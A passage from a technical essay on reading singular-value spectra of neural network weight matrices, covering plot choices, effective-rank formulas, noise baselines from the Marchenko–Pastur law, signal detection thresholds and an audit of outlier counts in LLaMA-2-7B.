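Squaring the singular values changes a linear plot much more than a logarithmic one. On a linear scree plot of the noise example, the value at position 512 is 41% as high as the first, but its square is only 16% as high as the first square. Plotting the squares therefore makes the noise look much more concentrated in its first few directions.

Squaring the singular values changes a histogram even more. For a square noise matrix, the histogram of singular values is a quarter circle, with 13% of the values in the lowest tenth of the range and 39% in the upper half. After squaring, 40% are in the lowest tenth and 18% in the upper half. The histogram now has a spike near zero and a long thin tail to the right, so it looks heavy-tailed even though the matrix entries are Gaussian.

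Some programs compute singular values as the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. This raises the rounding floor because the error is relative to the largest squared singular value. In float32, singular values smaller than about 0.03% of the largest are lost to rounding error. Some of the smallest eigenvalues may come out negative, and a logarithmic plot usually omits those points without warning.

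Another common choice is to divide every singular value by the largest. This makes matrices of different scales comparable, but it makes the whole curve depend on one value. If a noise matrix with its edge at 2 gains one outlier at 10, the normalised bulk starts at 0.2 instead of 1, so it appears to have shrunk to a fifth of its size although it has hardly changed. Dividing by the root mean square of the singular values is less sensitive to outliers. In a 1024 × 1024 matrix, the same outlier lowers the normalised bulk by only about 5%.

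Altaf divides each spectrum by its largest singular value when comparing fine-tuning updates with noise. In the instruction-tuned version of a small Qwen model, the top direction of an update holds on average 4.2% of the energy, against 0.6% in noise. If the update and the noise have equal total energy, the update's largest singular value is about 2.6 times that of the noise, so normalisation alone lowers the rest of the update's curve by that factor relative to the noise curve. Altaf repeated a comparison with the top direction removed, and the update remained much more concentrated than noise, so the difference is not due to one outlying direction.

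### Averaging over layers

An average spectrum can have a shape that none of the individual spectra has. Suppose each of 24 matrices has a sharp drop, but at a different position. Their average slopes down smoothly, and someone who sees only the average would conclude that no matrix has a clear cutoff. Averaging can also make a large outlier in one matrix look like a mild outlier in every matrix. If the largest singular value is 10 in one matrix and 2 in the other 23, the average is 2.33.

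Averaging over matrices of different shapes can also produce a curve that describes none of them. Altaf's plot covers 168 matrices from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The query and output matrices are square, the key and value matrices have a ratio of 1:7, and the MLP matrices have a ratio of about 1:5.4. For noise matrices of these shapes, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the smallest singular value at about 0% of the largest for query and output, 45% for key and value, and 40% for MLP. The average noise curve ends at about 30%, although no individual noise curve ends there.

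Altaf's comparison is still fair because the noise curve averages over the same mix of matrix shapes as the trained curve. But neither curve would be a suitable baseline for an individual query matrix. Drawing each matrix as a thin line, with a separate panel for each shape, avoids this problem and also shows how much the layers differ.

### Bins and colours

A single outlier is easier to miss in a histogram with wide bins. If the 1024 × 1024 noise matrix had one, the outlier's bar on a plot ten centimetres tall would be about 3 millimetres high with bins of width 0.05 and about 0.3 millimetres with bins of width 0.5.

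Wide bins can also hide an outlier by grouping it with the bulk. A value of 2.08 is 4% above the edge, which is strong evidence of structure for a matrix of this size. But a bin from 1.8 to 2.1 would put it in the same bar as about 38 ordinary noise values. A logarithmic count axis does not always help, because a bar containing one value has no height if the axis starts at one. The safest solution is to mark each value beyond the edge with its own tick below the histogram.

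Heatmaps reduce each head's spectrum to one number, such as the largest singular value, and show it as a colour in a grid of layers and heads. GPT-2-medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so its grid has 384 cells. If 383 of the numbers lie between 1 and 3 and the last is 40, a linear colour scale gives the 383 heads only 5% of its range, so they look identical and only the last one stands out. A logarithmic colour scale would give them 30% of the range.

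Rescaling the colours within each layer has the opposite effect. Every row then runs from the lightest colour to the darkest, even if its heads differ by only 1%, and differences between layers disappear. A fixed scale centred on the noise baseline keeps both kinds of difference visible. The caption should list any values that the scale clips.

### Which axis for which question

| Question | Suitable plot |
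|---|---|
| Are there values beyond the noise edge? | Linear axis, enlarged around the edge, with the noise curve overlaid |
| Does the matrix lack rank? | Semi-log scree plot, with the rounding floor marked |
| How much energy do the first k directions hold? | Running total of energy against k, on linear axes |
| Do the values decline exponentially? | Semi-log scree plot, cut at the highest possible rank |
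| Could noise mix neighbouring singular vectors? | Linear scree plot, which shows absolute gaps |
| Do the smallest values differ from noise? | Semi-log plot against position counted from the small end |

The last question is easy to neglect because a linear plot leaves little room for small values. In the noise example, everything after position 1000 lies in the bottom 2% of the height. Staats and colleagues argue that this end of the spectrum matters too, but a departure from noise there would be nearly invisible on a linear plot, even though that plot shows large outliers best. A logarithmic axis makes the departure visible, but it also magnifies the random variation of the smallest values. Showing the spread over many noise matrices, instead of a single noise curve, helps readers distinguish a real departure from random variation.

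## Effective-rank numbers and cutoffs

An effective rank is a number that measures how many singular values of a matrix are large enough to matter. Papers use at least half a dozen formulas for it, often under the same name, and two of them can differ by a factor of five on the same matrix. The formulas also give different values for a matrix of pure noise, so an effective rank of 200 means little without the formula and the shape of the matrix.

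### Counting values above a cutoff

The simplest method is to choose a tolerance, usually a fraction of the largest singular value, and count the values above it. Another is to choose a share of the energy, such as 90%, 95% or 99%, and find the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

reaches that share. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this k is the lowest rank at which a copy of the matrix can have a squared error of at most 10%, 5% or 1% of the energy. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, use the 90% share, alongside six other effective ranks, in a study of 679 real networks that range from brain wiring diagrams to social networks.

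Both methods return a whole number, which can be mistaken for a fixed property of the matrix. The table below shows their results for two made-up spectra of 200 values each. The smooth spectrum starts at 10 and halves every ten positions. In the spectrum with a gap, the first 20 values fall evenly from 10 to 5, and the other 180 are below 0.005.

| Cutoff | Smooth spectrum | Spectrum with a gap |
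|---|---|---|
| Above 10% of the largest value | 34 | 20 |
| Above 1% of the largest value | 67 | 20 |
| Above 0.1% of the largest value | 100 | 20 |
| 90% of the energy | 17 | 16 |
| 95% of the energy | 22 | 18 |
| 99% of the energy | 34 | 20 |

In the smooth spectrum, every tenfold reduction of the tolerance adds 33 to the effective rank. Nothing in the spectrum justifies choosing one tolerance over another, so the rank depends on the analyst's choice. In the spectrum with a gap, every tolerance between 0.005 and 5 gives an effective rank of 20.

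The gap also protects the count against small errors in the weights. With the tolerance at 0.1, an error whose largest singular value is 0.09 leaves the count at 20 in the second spectrum, because it cannot move any value far enough to cross the tolerance. In the smooth spectrum, neighbouring values near 0.1 are only about 0.007 apart, so an error of that size can already change the count. (A tolerance below the rounding floor counts rounding errors as well.)

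An energy cutoff can split a group of large singular values because it is not based on gaps in the spectrum. At 90%, it leaves out four of the 20 large values in the second spectrum, although no gap separates them from the other 16. It is still reasonable for controlling approximation error, but it does not show where the large values end.

Some analysts try to avoid choosing a cutoff by having a program find the elbow of the scree plot. In the version that Thibeault and colleagues describe, the program draws a straight line from the first point to the last and picks the point farthest from the line. Practically every scree plot has such a point. For a square noise matrix, it falls about 27% of the way along under the Marchenko–Pastur law, even though the curve there is almost straight.

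In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli discuss a related problem in signal processing, in which they wanted to adjust a model's parameters until a certain matrix lost rank. The usual method was to minimize one small singular value. When they added a little noise to the data, this value gave almost no indication of the right parameters. A measure that used the whole spectrum and could take fractional values did much better.

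### Measures without a cutoff

Del Giudice (2020), writing for psychologists, describes the idea behind such measures as replacing the real variables with an equivalent number of independent dimensions of equal variance. A weight matrix with k equal singular values and all others zero should therefore have an effective rank of k. All the formulas below meet this condition, but they give different results whenever the nonzero singular values are unequal.

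Let qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼσⱼ² be the i-th singular value's share of the energy, and let pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼσⱼ be its share of the sum of the singular values.

- Stable rank: 1/q₁, which equals Σσ² / σ₁².
- Participation ratio: 1 / Σqᵢ², which equals (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴.
- Entropy rank on squared singular values: exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ).
- Entropy rank on singular values: exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The 2 × 2 matrix from the first section has singular values of 6.71 and 2.24. Its energy shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and its shares of the plain sum are 0.75 and 0.25. The stable rank is 1/0.9 = 1.11, and the participation ratio is 1/(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22. The entropy of the energy shares is 0.325, which gives an effective rank of exp(0.325) = 1.38. The entropy of the plain shares is 0.562, which gives 1.75. Doubling every entry of the matrix doesn't change the shares, so all four effective-rank numbers stay the same.

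The four measures follow this order for every spectrum, with stable rank lowest, although some or all can be equal. Thibeault and colleagues prove a similar ordering that includes the nuclear rank, Σσ / σ₁, which lies between the stable rank and the entropy rank computed from singular values. The same matrix can therefore look lower-dimensional in a paper that reports stable rank than in one that reports another of these measures.

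The effective-rank measures have a fixed order for any one matrix, but which of two matrices has the higher effective rank can depend on the measure. Spectrum A below is an example from Thibeault and colleagues, who give only its entropy rank computed on singular values. The other numbers are calculated from the formulas. Spectrum B has three equal singular values.

| Measure | A: one 5 and nine 1s | B: three 3s and seven 0s |
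|---|---|---|
| Nonzero values | 10 | 3 |
| Components for 90% of the energy | 7 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Participation ratio | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Entropy rank, squared values | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Entropy rank, singular values | 7.9 | 3.0 |

Stable rank and participation ratio are lower for A, but every other measure in the table is lower for B. Those two measures give most of the weight to A's first direction, which holds 74% of the energy. A's nine small values hold only 26% of the energy but make up 64% of the sum of the singular values, so they dominate the entropy rank on singular values.

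Stable rank is the most sensitive to a single outlier because its denominator uses only the largest singular value. Shifting the mean of a 768 × 768 noise matrix by 10% of the standard deviation adds one outlier and lowers the stable rank from 192 to about 79. The participation ratio drops from 384 to about 369, and the entropy rank on singular values from 618 to about 617. Someone tracking only the stable rank during training could mistake this outlier for a collapse of the whole spectrum.

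This sensitivity is useful when the largest amplification matters most. If the input to a matrix is Gaussian noise with variance one in every coordinate, the output has an average energy of Σσ². An input signal of length one produces an output energy of at most σ₁². The stable rank is the first quantity divided by the second, so the lower it is, the better the matrix can amplify one particular signal above noise. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) gives a bound of this kind for the layers of a neural network. It also explains that algorithm designers use the stable rank because, when it is much smaller than the number of columns, a few columns are enough to estimate WWᵀ accurately.

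### Two entropy ranks under one name

Roy and Vetterli define effective rank with unsquared singular values. They remark that its basic properties still hold, with minor changes, if one measures the size of the spectrum with other norms, and that one extreme choice recovers the ordinary rank. They illustrate their definition with a 4 × 4 matrix whose entries depend on a correlation ρ. The effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0, and the formula gives about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.5 at ρ = 0.9, while the ordinary rank remains 4.

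The effective rank has a concrete meaning, based on a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell. Suppose the variances of many independent random vectors along their main directions are the singular values of the matrix. Products of components from these vectors can be approximated using only some of the possible terms. The effective rank is the number of terms needed per vector, on average, as the number of vectors grows.

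This interpretation helps in choosing between the squared and unsquared versions for a weight matrix. If the inputs to W vary equally in all directions, the variances of the outputs along their main directions are the squared singular values, so Campbell's result gives the squared version. This is also Roy and Vetterli's effective rank of WWᵀ. The unsquared version gives more weight to small singular values, which matters when checking whether the weak directions are still present.

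Recent papers use both squared and unsquared singular values, sometimes without comment. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses unsquared values in a number meant to predict how much compression will damage a language model, but describes the result as showing how the matrix's energy is spread, which would be accurate only for squared values. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses the unsquared formula for weight matrices. It applies the same formula to the covariance matrix of a layer's output vectors, whose singular values are proportional to the squares of those of the centred data. Its effective ranks for outputs are therefore the squared version, and comparing them directly with those for weights would be misleading.

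### What the measures give for noise

The table below follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law. The middle column is for a square n × n noise matrix. The right column is for a noise matrix whose longer side is four times its shorter side m.

| Measure | Square | 1:4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values above 10% of the largest | 0.87n | 1.00m |
| Components for 90% of the energy | 0.51n | 0.76m |
| Components for 95% of the energy | 0.61n | 0.86m |
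| Components for 99% of the energy | 0.77n | 0.97m |
| Stable rank | 0.25n | 0.44m |
| Participation ratio | 0.50n | 0.80m |
| Entropy rank, squared values | 0.61n | 0.88m |
| Entropy rank, singular values | 0.81n | 0.97m |

In a square noise matrix, half the components carry 90% of the energy, so finding this in a square weight matrix doesn't distinguish it from noise. In a 1:4 matrix, the same finding would be a real departure from noise, because in a noise matrix of that shape it takes 76% of the components to reach 90%.

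Three of the measures have short formulas for other shapes. If c is the shorter side divided by the longer one, the stable rank of noise is m/(1 + √c)², the participation ratio is m/(1 + c), and the entropy rank on squared values is m·exp(−c/2). The unsquared entropy rank has no equally simple formula, so it requires numerical integration or simulation. For square matrices, *Optimized Analog Information Multiplexing Across Custom-Tailored MetaCavity Configurations* (2019), a physics paper, sets up the integral from the quarter-circle law and also simulates 10,000 Gaussian 100 × 100 matrices.

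These values are exact only in the limit of large matrices, but the error is usually small. Zhu, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Neural Spectral Capacity*, measured the error of the large-matrix formula for another quantity, the sum of ln(1 + σ²) over all singular values. The relative error was below 0.4% for matrices with a shorter side of 128, and about 0.01% at 1024. The limit is less accurate for the stable rank, which depends on a single edge value, the largest singular value. For a 768 × 768 noise matrix, the stable rank is typically about 1% above the limit.

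Noise also makes any fixed boundary for "low rank" doubtful. Thibeault and colleagues mention that an effective rank could be called low when it is below n/2, but they do not adopt this cutoff. By that standard, the stable rank of a square noise matrix would be low, its participation ratio would be exactly on the boundary, and its entropy rank would be high.

Their main result is that the stable rank of a real network is usually below 10% of its number of nodes, well below the 25% for zero-mean noise. However, most of the networks they collected are unweighted, so the matrices contain only zeros and ones and have a positive mean. The shifted noise matrix above, with a mean of only 10% of the standard deviation, also has a stable rank of about 10% of n. A suitable baseline would therefore need the same mean as the network's matrix, and part of the low stable rank may just reflect that mean.

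Comparing effective-rank numbers across architectures without a baseline mostly compares the architectures' sizes and shapes. Zhu and colleagues tracked their score during the training of ten GPT-2 models chosen to differ in size. The score rose in every model, but the models ranked in the same order after training as before. Zhu and colleagues use this result to choose between designs before training them. Measuring what training has done to a matrix requires first removing the part of the number that the architecture fixes.

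### Comparing Muon with Adam

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, use effective rank to compare two optimisers. An optimiser updates the weights using gradients, which show how each weight affects the error. Adam, a standard choice, rescales the change to each weight separately. Muon works on a whole weight matrix, averaging its recent gradients and setting all the nonzero singular values of that average to 1. In practice it approximates this with about five rounds of matrix multiplication. Each Muon update therefore changes the matrix equally strongly in every direction the averaged gradient contains.

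The main experiments train a language model with 160 million parameters on web text for 10,000 steps. Wang and colleagues repeat the spectral measurements with 10 random seeds and in models with and without a gate-projection, then look for the same pattern in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They follow four numbers during training, all computed from squared singular values:

- normalised entropy, which is the entropy of the energy shares divided by its maximum, ln n;
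- effective rank, which is the squared version of the entropy rank, although the paper cites Roy and Vetterli for it;
- top-k energy, which is the share of the energy in the k largest singular values, with k = 10 in the plots;
- a quantile ratio, which is the 75th percentile of the squared singular values divided by the 25th.

Effective rank and normalised entropy contain the same information, since the effective rank is n, the number of singular values, raised to the power of the normalised entropy. Differences look smaller in normalised entropy because it is logarithmic. In a matrix with 768 singular values, halving the effective rank lowers the normalised entropy by only 0.10. Top-10 energy and the quantile ratio provide further information. Top-10 energy is sensitive to a few strong directions, while the quantile ratio is unaffected by them and measures how unequal the middle of the spectrum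 is.

Spectra are flatter under Muon by all four measures. In the value, output and MLP matrices, the entropy and effective rank are higher than under Adam, while the top-10 energy and the quantile ratio are lower. In the smaller model, the difference is present from the start of training for the value, output and down-projection matrices. Muon's curves hardly vary between seeds, but Adam's fluctuate during training and depend strongly on the seed.

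Comparing Muon with Adam does not require a noise baseline. Both train matrices of the same shapes, so each matrix has the same noise value under either optimiser, and dividing by it would not change the ratio of their effective ranks. With 10 seeds, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The top-10 energy and the quantile ratio agree, which shows that the difference is not limited to a few outliers. The study gives good evidence that Muon produces flatter spectra than Adam in these models.

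Wang and colleagues also conclude that the flatter spectra support richer feature representations. This requires the additional directions to contain something learned, and the four numbers are not enough to establish that. The noise values below assume a 768-dimensional stream, which is usual for a model of this size, and an MLP with four times as many neurons.

| Measure | Noise, 768 × 768 | Noise, 768 × 3072 |
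|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Effective rank (squared values) | 466 | 678 |
| Top-10 energy | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| Quantile ratio | 10.3 | 2.4 |

Suppose a value matrix had an effective rank of 450 under Muon and 300 under Adam. (These numbers are invented because the paper presents its spectral results only as curves.) The Muon matrix would be at 97% of the noise value and the Adam matrix at 64%. This difference could equally mean that Muon learned to use 150 more directions, or that training with Adam clearly changed the spectrum from that of noise while training with Muon barely did.

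There are two reasons to take the second account seriously. The experiments on web text use no weight decay, so the weights' random initial values remain in the matrix at full strength. Muon's update rule also amplifies weak directions of the averaged gradient, whether they reflect a rare fact or the random choice of training examples. If the updates were entirely random, their sum would approach a Gaussian noise matrix, which has an effective rank of 0.61n. Even a value above 0.61n would not be enough to tell the accounts apart, because a single Muon update from a full-rank gradient has an effective rank of n whatever the gradient contains.

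The four numbers are hard to compare between matrices of different shapes because their noise values differ. A quantile ratio of 5 would mean a spectrum flatter than noise for a square value matrix but more uneven than noise for a 1:4 down-projection.

The paper's theory has a similar gap. In a one-layer model that stores facts as pairs of input and output directions, Muon strengthens all the facts almost equally, so a flat spectrum in that model consists of learned facts. For Adam, the smallest singular value of an update can be less than 25% of the largest, which Wang and colleagues call pronounced decay. That is a wide spread compared with Muon's nearly equal values, but in a large square noise matrix the smallest value is usually less than a thousandth of the largest.

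Tests of what the models learned give better evidence that Muon's additional directions are useful. In one experiment, models learned facts about invented people, some of whom appeared in the training data far more often than others. For the rarest group, with six training questions each, the model trained with Muon got the first token of the answer right 97.6% of the time after 10,000 steps, compared with 26.4% for Adam. Using Muon only for the value, output and MLP matrices gave 95.4%, and using it only for the query and key matrices gave 28.6%.

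Muon also flattens the spectra of the query and key matrices, but using it for those matrices alone reduced the validation loss (the prediction error on held-out text) on web text only from 3.92 to 3.89, while using it everywhere reduced it to 3.57. Wang and colleagues explain that query and key matrices do not store facts, so flatter spectra should not help them. This is plausible, but it also means that a rise in effective rank is not enough to predict an improvement. Removing the additional directions and measuring the change in loss would test their value more directly.

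Whether a higher effective rank is better also depends on the application. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* links lower stable ranks in deep networks to smaller errors on new data, but it links higher stable ranks to better performance in collaborative filtering, which recommends items to people based on the choices of others.

### How to report an effective rank

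Anyone reporting an effective rank should state the formula, including whether it squares the singular values and which cutoff it uses. They should also give the ratio of the effective rank to its value for a noise matrix of the same shape. For example, suppose the entropy rank on squared singular values is 400 for a 768 × 768 query matrix and 500 for a 3072 × 768 up-projection. The up-projection has the higher effective rank, but its spectrum is more concentrated relative to noise, with a ratio of 0.74 against 0.86 for the query matrix.

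When a paper averages or adds effective ranks over several matrices, the noise values must be averaged or added in the same way. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* adds up the effective ranks of four matrices in each transformer block, including a combined query-key-value matrix that is not square, so the baseline for the total is the sum of four noise values, each calculated for the shape of its matrix. If a matrix has a few huge entries, a shuffled copy gives a better baseline than the formulas. The OV and QK matrices of attention heads are products of two matrices, so they need a separate baseline for any of these measures, including the participation ratio.

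## Telling outliers from noise

To count the singular values of a trained matrix that stand out from noise, analysts estimate the noise variance σ², use the Marchenko–Pastur law to compute the upper edge of the noise spectrum, and count the values above it. The matrix's shape is known exactly, and the edge varies little by chance when the matrix is large. The estimate of σ is the least reliable part, because the spectrum used to make it contains learned structure as well as noise.

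### Estimating the noise scale

The simplest estimate of the noise variance σ² is the variance of all the entries, but this counts learned structure as noise. If learned structure holds a fraction f of the energy, the estimate of σ is too high by a factor of 1/√(1 − f), which is a 41% error when f = 0.5. A shuffled baseline has the same bias because shuffling keeps the energy, although it does allow for entries that are not Gaussian.

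The median singular value is less sensitive to a few strong directions. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) estimates σ√n by dividing the measured median by the median that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for a noise matrix of the same shape with σ√n = 1. For a square matrix the predicted median is 0.808, so a measured median of 0.5 gives σ√n = 0.62 and a noise edge at 2σ√n = 1.24.

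A third approach fits the law to the bulk. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compare two ways of doing this:

- Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) drops the largest and smallest fifth of the singular values. It then finds the σ that best matches the remaining 60% to the values the law predicts at the same positions in the ordering.
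- Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a small bell curve whose width depends on the distance between nearby values. The sum of these curves is a smooth histogram, and the method picks the σ whose Marchenko–Pastur curve lies closest to it.

Suppose a large square noise matrix with σ√n = 1 also contains many learned directions, one for every ten singular values, each with a strength of 5. The noise alone would have its edge at 2. The four estimates below follow from the law.

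| Estimate of σ | Error | Estimated edge |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of all entries | +87% | 3.74 |
| Shuffled matrix | +87% | 3.74 |
| Median singular value | +6% | 2.12 |
| BEMA | +7% | 2.15 |

The median and BEMA still err because every outlier pushes the other values down the list, so the middle value of the list is no longer the middle of the noise. An additional direction at 3.3 would be an obvious outlier under these two estimates but would go undetected under the first two.

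Estimating σ from the median can also give too low a value. If rows of unequal scale widen a noise spectrum, an edge calculated from the median falls inside the bulk, and ordinary noise above it is counted as structure. Fitting the bulk also cannot show that it is noise, as the growing bulk of the very small GPT illustrated.

Nishikawa and colleagues also raise the edge slightly to allow for random variation in finite matrices, so that the largest singular value of a pure noise matrix has only a 10% chance of exceeding it. For a 768 × 768 matrix, this raises the edge by about 0.17%, far less than the errors in the table.

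### When a signal becomes visible

Even with the right σ, a learned direction may not produce an outlier. Take a square noise matrix with its edge at 2 and add a rank-one signal of strength θ, which turns an input along a direction v into an output of length θ along a direction u. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that for large matrices the signal produces an outlier only if θ exceeds 1. The outlier then appears at

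θ + 1/θ,

and the squared overlap between its singular vectors and the true directions is

1 − 1/θ².

The squared overlap of two unit vectors is the square of their dot product. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions.

The outlier lies above θ because the noise adds to the signal's output. An input along v produces a signal output of length θ and a noise output of length about 1 in an unrelated direction, for a total length of about √(θ² + 1). Tilting the input slightly towards directions that the noise happens to map onto u makes the output longer still, so the top singular vector no longer points exactly along v. For θ below 1, the noise alone can produce an output of length 2, so the top singular vector is almost unrelated to v.

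| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 0.96 |

At θ = 1.5, the outlier appears at 1.5 + 0.67 = 2.17, which is 8% above the edge and easy to detect in a matrix with several hundred rows. The squared overlap between the measured and true directions is 1 − 1/2.25 = 0.56, so they are about 42 degrees apart. An analyst could be confident that the signal exists and still misunderstand what it does.

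A signal of strength 1.1 produces a singular value only 0.5% above the edge. In a 768 × 768 matrix, chance moves the largest singular value by about that much, so a signal needs a strength of roughly 1.13 to produce a singular value larger than any in 99% of noise matrices.

A matrix without outliers can therefore still contain signals. Twenty signals with a strength of 0.9 would hold 2% of the energy of a 768 × 768 matrix and produce no outliers. Overestimating σ can hide stronger signals too. If learned structure holds 20% of the energy and the analyst uses the variance of all entries, the estimated edge is 2.24, and every signal with a strength below 1.62 produces a singular value below that edge.

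Weaker signals can be detected in a rectangular matrix than in a square one. If c is the shorter side divided by the longer one, the threshold is c to the power ¼, or 0.71 for a 1:4 matrix. A signal of strength 1 appears there at 1.58, just above the noise edge at 1.5. The squared overlap between the observed and true singular vectors is 0.60 on the shorter side and 0.375 on the longer side. In the MLP layers of BERT-base, a weak signal's direction in the residual stream would therefore be easier to recover than its direction among the 3072 neurons.

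The threshold exists because noise spreads out the singular values. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also analyse a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1, and find that a signal of any strength is visible. A signal of strength 0.5 moves one singular value up to 1.28 and another down to 0.78. In a network with orthogonal initialisation, a learned direction may therefore show up at both the small and large ends of the spectrum.

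These formulas assume that the signal is independent of the noise and that the number of signals stays fixed as the matrix grows. *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (2026) lets the number of signals grow, provided that it grows more slowly than the matrix. If many signals have the same strength, their singular vectors cannot be told apart, but the space they span can still be estimated with the same accuracy. The independence assumption is harder to justify, because gradients depend on the network's random initial weights. Berlyand and colleagues describe the split into noise and low-rank signal as a modelling device, not as a claim about trained vision transformers.

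### A cutoff for cleaning a matrix

To recover a low-rank signal as accurately as possible from a noisy square matrix, Gavish and Donoho keep only the singular values above 4/√3 ≈ 2.309 times σ√n, where σ is the noise level. This cutoff is 15% above the noise edge. If σ is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value.

Dropping a signal of strength θ leaves a squared error of θ². Keeping its term in the decomposition leaves a squared error of 2 + 3/θ², because the term's singular value is too large and its vectors point partly in the wrong direction. The two errors are equal at θ² = 3. A signal of strength √3 produces a singular value of √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, which is the cutoff.

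At θ = 1.5, dropping the signal leaves an error of 2.25 and keeping it leaves 3.33. The outlier at 2.17 comes from a real signal, but deleting it gives a cleaner matrix. Just above the edge, keeping the term leaves about five times as much error as dropping it. Even keeping exactly as many terms as there are true signals would do no better than the cutoff, and sometimes worse. Gavish and Donoho point out that the elbow of a scree plot for a low-rank signal in noise lies near the edge, so cutting at the elbow keeps terms that increase the error.

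A better rule shrinks the singular values instead of only keeping or deleting them. For a square matrix, the best such rule replaces each value y above the edge with √(y² − 4). The outlier at 2.17 becomes 0.83, which is the signal's strength multiplied by its squared overlap.

The cutoffs depend on shape. The table gives the noise edge and the optimal cutoff as multiples of the median singular value.

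| Shape | Noise edge | Gavish–Donoho cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.48 | 2.86 |
| 1:2 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
| 1:4 | 1.57 | 1.84 |
| 1:10 | 1.34 | 1.61 |

Applying the square-matrix coefficient of 2.858 to a 1:4 matrix would set the cutoff 82% above the noise edge and miss many signals.

For weight matrices, the edge is better for judging whether structure exists, and the higher cutoff for judging which singular vectors are accurate enough to use. But the cutoff minimises the error in the matrix's entries, which may not minimise the damage to the network. Its formulas also assume few signals. In simulations with 50 × 50 matrices, Gavish and Donoho found that the predicted errors were already inaccurate with four signals, or 8% of the singular values.

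### Cutoffs on trained networks

Nishikawa and colleagues tested the two bulk fits on an MLP and on modified versions of LeNet and AlexNet. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They used the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi to estimate each outlier's squared overlap with the unknown signal, then averaged the estimates, giving more weight to outliers further beyond the threshold.

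The two fits sometimes gave clearly different counts. On CIFAR-10, BEMA found 226 outliers in the first layer of the MLP, which has 1024 singular values, and Gaussian broadening found 260. In a LeNet layer with 500 singular values, the counts were 138 and 117. But the average overlaps were nearly the same, at 0.969 and 0.971 for the MLP layer. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed all singular values below the threshold from every layer of that LeNet, accuracy was 76.3% with either method.

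The choice between two careful fits seems to matter little for these networks. The overlap score is weaker evidence that the outliers recover a true signal, because nobody knows the true signal in a trained network. Nishikawa and colleagues confirmed the formula on artificial matrices with two known signals, where the estimated and actual overlaps agreed to within 0.001. But the formula assumes only a few signals, and in the trained layers up to 28% of the singular values were outliers.

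The score and the test accuracy moved together as more of a layer's largest singular values were kept, with average correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. Many quantities that rise quickly and then level off would correlate with accuracy in the same way.

They do not test Gavish and Donoho's cutoff, arguing that in matrices of limited size, random components could exceed it and be counted as signals. This objection seems misplaced, because the cutoff for a square matrix is 15% above the edge, and chance moves the largest noise value by only about 1% in matrices with a few hundred rows.

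Singular values inside the noise range can still be useful. When Nishikawa and colleagues removed them in an experiment on batch sizes, the MLP's accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.3% to 94.2%. They chose networks in which a statistical test had rejected heavy-tailed spectra and trained them all with plain stochastic gradient descent. The results may not carry over to language models, which developers usually train with other optimisers.

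Berlyand and colleagues tested the edge as a guide to pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. Their vision transformer classified 85.11% of test images correctly before pruning. The table shows accuracy after pruning and brief retraining.

| Pruning method | Half the weights removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights first | 81.67% | 67.44% |
| Weights from the part below the noise edge | 82.57% | 71.53% |
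| Noise fit sets each layer's budget, useful weights restored | 83.27% | 77.94% |

The second method beats the first, so the edge helps identify what can be removed from a network. But the third method, which uses the fit only to decide how much to remove from each layer, beats both. Berlyand and colleagues conclude that deleting the part below the edge is too coarse for these networks.

### Auditing outlier counts in 11 transformers

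Dewage and colleagues report far more outliers than these image networks have. In LLaMA-2-7B, an average query matrix has 1,519 outliers among its 4,096 singular values, holding 87.8% of the energy, and an average value matrix has 1,392, holding 79.0%. If more than a third of the directions in each matrix really exceeded the noise edge, this would be strong evidence of learned structure throughout attention.

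The counts depend on the study's estimate of the noise variance, which is the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. The calculations below assume that the edge is this variance times (1 + √γ)², the standard formula for a variance on this scale.

For a square matrix, γ is 1, so the estimated edge is 2 · 2² / 4, or twice the median squared singular value. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the true edge is 6.1 times the median. The estimate is too low because the estimator treats the median as the midpoint between the two edges of the bulk. In the units used above, the squared singular values of a square noise matrix run from 0 to 4, so the midpoint is 2, but most of them are small and their median is only 0.65.

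The procedure therefore counts every value between 2 and 6.1 times the median as signal, even in a matrix of pure noise. For a 4096 × 4096 noise matrix, it would report about 1,290 outliers containing 72% of the energy.

| Matrix | Shape | Reported outliers | Pure noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4096 × 4096 | 1,519 (87.8% of energy) | 1,290 (72%) | 1.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 4096 × 4096 | 1,392 (79.0%) | 1,290 (72%) | 1.1 |
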